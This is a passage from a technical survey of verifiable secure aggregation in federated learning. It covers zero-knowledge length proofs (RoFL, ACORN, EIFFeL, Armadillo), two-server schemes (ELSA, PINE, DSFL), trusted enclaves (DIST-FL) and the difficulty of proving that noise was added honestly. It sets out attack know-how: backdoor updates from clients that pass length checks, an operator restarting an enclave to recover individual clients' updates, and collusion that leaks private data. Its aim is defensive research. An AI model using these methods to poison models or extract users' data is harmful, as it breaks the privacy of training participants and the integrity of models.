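The method needs roughly twice as many rounds as there are clients, which rules it out for a network of a million phones. Detection also got worse with more clients. In a simplified version, the F1 score fell from 83% with 50 clients to 24% with 200, although the full method declined less. Kerkouche and colleagues didn't test backdoors, and acknowledge that attackers who know the detector could avoid it by attacking irregularly.

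Distributed noise makes this kind of detection harder too. Attackers who send updates with very large norms still stand out, but the noise hides those who stay within the clipping bound just as well as it hides honest clients.

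## Checking hidden updates and hidden noise

A client can attach a zero-knowledge proof to its hidden update to show that the update's length is within the clipping bound, without revealing anything else about the update. This lets the server enforce clipping, which secure aggregation otherwise leaves to the clients. Proving that a client has added the right noise is much harder.

### Proving a length bound

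*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) builds these proofs into secure aggregation. Clients send a commitment to each value, which fixes the value without revealing it. The commitment to a value $w$ with a mask $r$ is the remainder when $g^w h^r$ is divided by a public number, where $g$ and $h$ are also public numbers.

In the toy case with clients A, B and C, let $g = 2$ and $h = 3$, and take remainders after division by 47. The masks cancel because they add up to 23 and $3^{23}$ leaves a remainder of 1.

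| Client | Value | Mask | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | $2^3 \times 3^4 = 648$, remainder 37 |
| B | 5 | 8 | $2^5 \times 3^8 = 209{,}952$, remainder 3 |
| C | 4 | 11 | $2^4 \times 3^{11} = 2{,}834{,}352$, remainder 17 |

The server multiplies 37, 3 and 17 and gets a remainder of 7. It then tries powers of 2 until it finds that $2^{12}$ also leaves 7, so the sum is 12. A's commitment of 37 doesn't reveal the 3, because every value from 0 to 22 produces 37 with some mask. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out an exponent unless it is small, as the entries of the summed update are.

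To prove a length bound $C$, the client and server do the following:

1. The client rounds each entry of its update to a whole number and commits to it.
2. The client proves that each entry lies within the allowed range.
3. The client commits to the square of each entry, and proves that each of these commitments contains the square of the right entry.
4. The server multiplies the commitments to the squares, which gives a commitment to the squared length. The client proves that this number is below $C^2$.
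5. The server checks the proofs, discards any update that fails and adds up the rest.

The range proofs work on binary digits. To show that 5 lies between 0 and 7, the client commits to the digits 1, 0 and 1. It proves that each digit $b$ satisfies $b(b-1) = 0$, which is true only of 0 and 1, and that the digits together represent the committed value. An update has far too many of these equations to check separately, so the client multiplies each one by a random number, chosen only after it has committed, and proves that their sum holds. If any equation were false, the sum would almost certainly be wrong.

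Step 2 is needed because the arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 100, for example, the square of 10 is 0, so without a limit on each entry, a huge update could appear to have length zero.

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) uses one 256-bit commitment for the whole update instead of a separate one for each entry. Its length proof relies on the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. Suppose the length limit is 6 and the update is (3, 1, 2), with a squared length of 14. The difference, 36 − 14 = 22, equals 16 + 4 + 1 + 1, so the client can prove that its entries and the four extra numbers 4, 2, 1 and 1 have squares adding up to 36. An update of (6, 2, 1) has a squared length of 41, so the four extra squares would have to add up to −5, which is impossible. The client must also prove that the sum of squares doesn't wrap around the modulus, but a loose limit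 on the size of the numbers is enough for that.

### The cost of proofs with one server

For a model with 262,000 weights, a RoFL client needed 157 seconds on a powerful machine and 514 seconds on a weaker one, and sent 75 MB. An ACORN client needed about 76 seconds on a laptop to prove that every entry in its update was within a limit, and sent about 1 MB. Proving a limit on the update's length takes slightly longer. For about a million weights, as in the running example, Bell and colleagues measured five minutes and 3.4 MB for ACORN. Their tests on a phone took about three times as long. RoFL's running time and the amount of data it sends grow in proportion to the model's size, so a million weights should take about ten minutes on the powerful machine and almost 290 MB.

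RoFL can save time by checking only a random selection of an update's entries, if the server limits each entry rather than the update's total length. This cut the client's time from 154 to 9 seconds. Lycklama and colleagues assume that at least 0.5% of a harmful update's entries exceed the limit, in which case about 3,700 checks miss it less than once in 100 million times. But if only one entry out of 262,000 is too large, the same number of checks misses it almost 99% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. Bell and colleagues, discussing a similar shortcut in *zPROBE*, object that changing one or a few entries by a large amount can corrupt a model.

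A server also needs a way to continue after it catches a client cheating. RoFL can discard an update with a false length proof, but it has to abandon the round if the masks don't cancel. The basic version of ACORN abandons the round in either case. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues point out in *EIFFeL* (2021) that a single malicious client could then stop training altogether.

In EIFFeL, the clients check one another's updates. Each client splits its update and its proof into secret shares and sends them to the others, who test the proof together without seeing the update. There are more shares than the test needs, so the server can correct for clients that lie about the result. It then removes the bad updates and recovers the sum of the rest. Besides length, EIFFeL can check any property of a single update that a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications can compute. With 100 clients,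 a tenth of them malicious, each round of training a digit classifier took 2.4 seconds, and the classifier became as accurate as an unpoisoned one. But the amount of data grows with the square of the number of clients. Bell and colleagues estimate that each of 1,000 clients would have to send 240 GB for a model with 262,000 weights.

A stronger version of ACORN removes cheating clients and sends less data, but it needs several more exchanges between the server and the clients. With 1,000 clients, it usually finishes within 9 to 13 rounds, according to *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025). The system presented in that paper, also called Armadillo, needs three. Clients encrypt their updates under short keys, and a committee of 512 clients helps the server recover only the sum of the keys. Phones drop out in each round, so having fewer rounds keeps more clients. If 1% dropped out per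 round, 20 rounds would lose about a fifth of them. Armadillo is meant for small models. With about 16,000 weights, a client spends 15 seconds on proofs and sends 660 KB.

Researchers disagree about whether these proofs preserve privacy against a malicious server. Bell and colleagues say they have proved that they do in the basic version of ACORN. Ma and colleagues argue that the usual proof technique can't work here, because it changes the output of a hash function after a client that proves facts about that output has already committed to it. Their argument casts doubt on the security proof but doesn't provide an attack. For Armadillo and the stronger version of ACORN, privacy is claimed only against a server that follows the protocol.

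### Splitting updates between two servers

Checks are much more efficient if two independent organisations each run a server. A client splits every value into two random-looking shares, for example 3 into 62 and 41 modulo 100, and sends one to each server. Neither share alone reveals the value. Each server adds up its own shares, and the two combine only their totals. They can also calculate the length of an update together without seeing the update. However, if the servers collude, they can combine each client's shares and read every value.

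In *ELSA*, by Rathee, Shen and colleagues, the clients prepare much of the random material for this calculation, and the servers verify that material. With 48 clients and 273,000 weights, ELSA took 7.3 seconds for a round of aggregation, compared with 2,229 seconds for RoFL. It was up to eight times faster than Prio, an older two-server system for collecting statistics, when both limited each entry. *PINE* (2023) verifies the length of secret-shared vectors and adds only a few percent to the data a client sends.

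ELSA keeps updates private as long as one of its two servers is honest. Each client knows which messages the servers should exchange about its update, so it sends both servers a short fingerprint of those messages. If one server deviates, the honest one notices and stops processing that client's update before anything leaks. But a malicious server can still falsify the total or let a poisoned update through, so the check on clients needs both servers to be honest. *SCIF*, by Su, Bangalore and colleagues, notes the same weakness in Prio and two other systems.

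*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) shows that lightweight schemes can be fragile. In LSFL, the system DSFL was designed to improve, each client adds random noise to its update for the first server and subtracts the same noise for the second. To help find outliers, the second server sends the first server half of each noisy copy minus the average update. If a single client tells the first server what it sent to the second, the first server can work out the average, then the copy every other client sent to the second server, and finally every client's update.

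Their replacement, DSFL, combines clients in groups and scores them by how far they deviate, which lowers the standing of suspicious clients over time. A round took 55.9 milliseconds and 1,088 KB, and the system withstood attacks by up to 30% of the clients. The attackers sent random noise or flipped labels, so the tests provide little evidence about careful backdoors. According to the paper's summary, DSFL no longer depends on honest-but-curious servers that don't collude, but its threat model still assumes that both servers follow the protocol.

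### Sealed hardware

Trusted hardware uses a sealed processing area, called an enclave, instead of proofs. The enclave can clip every update and run any robust aggregation rule, including those that secure aggregation prevents.

The operator still controls which messages reach the enclave and can restart it from an earlier saved state. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use both abilities to attack Krum, which outputs a single client's update. The operator runs Krum on all the updates, then restarts the enclave repeatedly, leaving out a different client each time. If leaving out a client changes the result, the first output was that client's update. The operator can then remove this client and repeat the attack on the others. With plain averaging and no minimum number of participants, the operator can learn a client's update by letting only that update through.

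DIST-FL spreads the work over several enclaves that keep a shared record, and nobody can undo entries once they are added. One enclave combines the updates, but only after enough others have reported which updates they received, so a single operator can't secretly leave clients out. Wu and colleagues tested it on 50 cloud machines in three data centres with up to 3,400 clients. It was about as fast as a single enclave and handled six times as much work as comparable systems.

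The measurements below come from different machines and model sizes, so they give only a rough idea of relative cost.

| System | What it checks | Whom one must trust | Measured cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Length or largest entry | The server to check; enough honest clients | 262,000 weights: 157 s and 75 MB per client | Lycklama and colleagues |
| EIFFeL | Any fixed formula for one update | The server to check; enough honest clients | 10,000 weights, 100 clients: 94 MB per client | Bell and colleagues |
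| ACORN, basic | Length or largest entry | The server to check; enough honest clients | 262,000 weights: 76 s and 1 MB per client | Bell and colleagues |
| Armadillo | Length and largest entry | A server that follows the protocol; most of the committee | 16,000 weights: 15 s and 660 KB per client | Ma and colleagues |
| Prio | Largest entry | One server for privacy, both for the check | 100,000 weights, 50 clients: 38 s in total, 59 MB per client | Rathee and colleagues |
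| ELSA | Length and largest entry | One server for privacy, both for the check | 273,000 weights, 48 clients: 7.3 s in total, 44 MB per client | Rathee and colleagues |
| PINE | Length | Servers that don't pool their shares | A few percent more data | *PINE* |
| DSFL | Deviation from other clients, in groups | Two servers that follow the protocol | 55.9 ms and 1,088 KB per round | Herath and colleagues |
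| DIST-FL | Any rule the enclave can run | The hardware, and enough of the servers | About the speed of one enclave | Wu and colleagues |

### Harmful updates that pass the check

A length proof, like clipping, limits an update's length but not its direction. Lycklama and colleagues tested how much this matters by including one malicious client in every round, out of 30 clients for handwritten digits and 40 for CIFAR-10.

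Lycklama and colleagues set the bound to 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates. Clients report these lengths themselves, and the median stays reasonable as long as fewer than half of the clients lie. Lycklama and colleagues consider the privacy loss from reporting the lengths marginal, but a differential privacy guarantee would have to account for it.

With this bound, backdoors for common inputs, such as ordinary 7s or green cars, succeeded less than 10% of the time throughout training. Backdoors for rare inputs succeeded more often. After 75 rounds, the model misread 7s written in the European style half the time, and after 500 rounds it mistook one airline's planes for trucks half the time. Adding a small pattern to ordinary pictures also made them rare enough for a backdoor to work.

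Training on mislabelled pictures was about as effective against rare inputs as writing the update directly. A client that does this follows every instruction and all its proofs are true, so a better proof of the update's length would not catch it. However, the attack needs many rounds. Single-round attacks failed even for rare inputs, and Lycklama and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to control more than 1% of a large network's clients to take part in round after round.

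### Why noise is harder to check

The numbers a client sends determine their length but don't show whether the client chose them at random, so a client that adds no noise can claim that it happened to draw zeros. In Armadillo, for example, each client must add small random errors when it encrypts its update. The client proves that these errors are small enough for the server to decrypt the sum, but not that they are random, so a client that sets them all to zero passes the check.

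Checking the size of the noise would rule out missing or excessive noise, but an attacker could still submit "noise" that points entirely towards a backdoor. In the running example, this would push the average 32 times as far as a clipped update can.

The client therefore has to prove that it didn't choose the noise. It can do so by generating the noise jointly with the server:

1. For each weight, the client commits to a list of secret bits and proves that each one is 0 or 1.
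2. The server then publishes an equally long list of random bits.
3. The client flips each secret bit wherever the published bit is 1, counts the ones and subtracts half the length of the list. The result is the noise.
4. The client proves that it submitted a clipped update plus exactly this noise.

For example, if the secret bits are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the published bits are 1, 1, 1, 0, the flipped list is 0, 1, 1, 1. It contains three ones, so the noise is 3 − 2 = 1. The client can't steer the noise because it commits to its secret bits before it sees the server's bits. The server can't calculate the noise without the secret bits. A client could still decide whether to drop out based on the noise it gets.

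This method is far too slow for large models. A list of $N$ bits produces noise with variance $N/4$. With the step size of 0.0003 used earlier for whole-number noise, each client's share has a standard deviation of about 105 steps, so it needs about 44,000 bits per weight, or 44 billion for the whole model. ACORN takes about 72 seconds to prove that a million hidden values are bits, so the proof would take about 35 days. A step size of 0.001 would reduce this to about three days but could lengthen the rounded updates by 12%. Other ways of generating noise use fewer bits but require more complicated proofs. Lycklama and colleagues avoided even proving that clients had expanded their masks correctly from short seeds, because they found that this required too much computation.

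Verified noise also doesn't help if a client reveals it to the server, so honest clients still have to add extra noise to make up for colluding ones.

The server also may not want to check the proofs. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues see no need to stop a server from accepting invalid updates, since that would only harm its own model. This argument doesn't apply to noise, which protects clients from the server. A malicious server could accept fake clients that add no noise, so honest clients would have to verify the proofs themselves.

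Having a few parties add the noise is easier. Two servers could each add the full amount of noise to their share of the sum before combining the totals. One honest server would then be enough for the privacy guarantee, but the standard deviation of the total noise would rise from 1 to 1.41. An enclave could instead clip the updates and add central noise once, which would give the accuracy of a trusted server and stop malicious clients from skipping either step.

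Restarting the enclave would undermine this protection. If the operator repeats the same aggregation 100 times with fresh noise and averages the results, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 to 0.1. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the bound on $\varepsilon$ for that round rises from 5.3 to about 98. If the enclave reuses the same noise, the operator can rerun the aggregation without one client and subtract the new sum from the original to get that client's exact clipped update. An enclave that adds noise therefore needs a record like DIST-FL's to stop it from releasing a second result for the same round.

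### What large deployments use

Ma and colleagues say that companies that train models across phones generally use a single server. People in the industry told Lycklama and colleagues that organisations had struggled to set up a second, independent server, even with an outside non-profit. Two-server systems are more established for collecting statistics. Rathee and colleagues list Firefox's usage data and the analysis of COVID-19 exposure notifications as examples.

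Bell and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, report that large deployments use secure aggregation for predictive typing and text selection. Production keyboard systems also train with DP-FTRL, and Google has used trusted hardware for keyboard statistics.

Bell and colleagues say that practical use depends crucially on getting correct results despite malicious clients, but their evidence for ACORN comes from benchmarks on a laptop and a phone. They tested only the basic version, which detects cheating but can't remove the cheater. The results for RoFL and Armadillo also come from prototypes, so they don't show how well the proofs would work across millions of phones.
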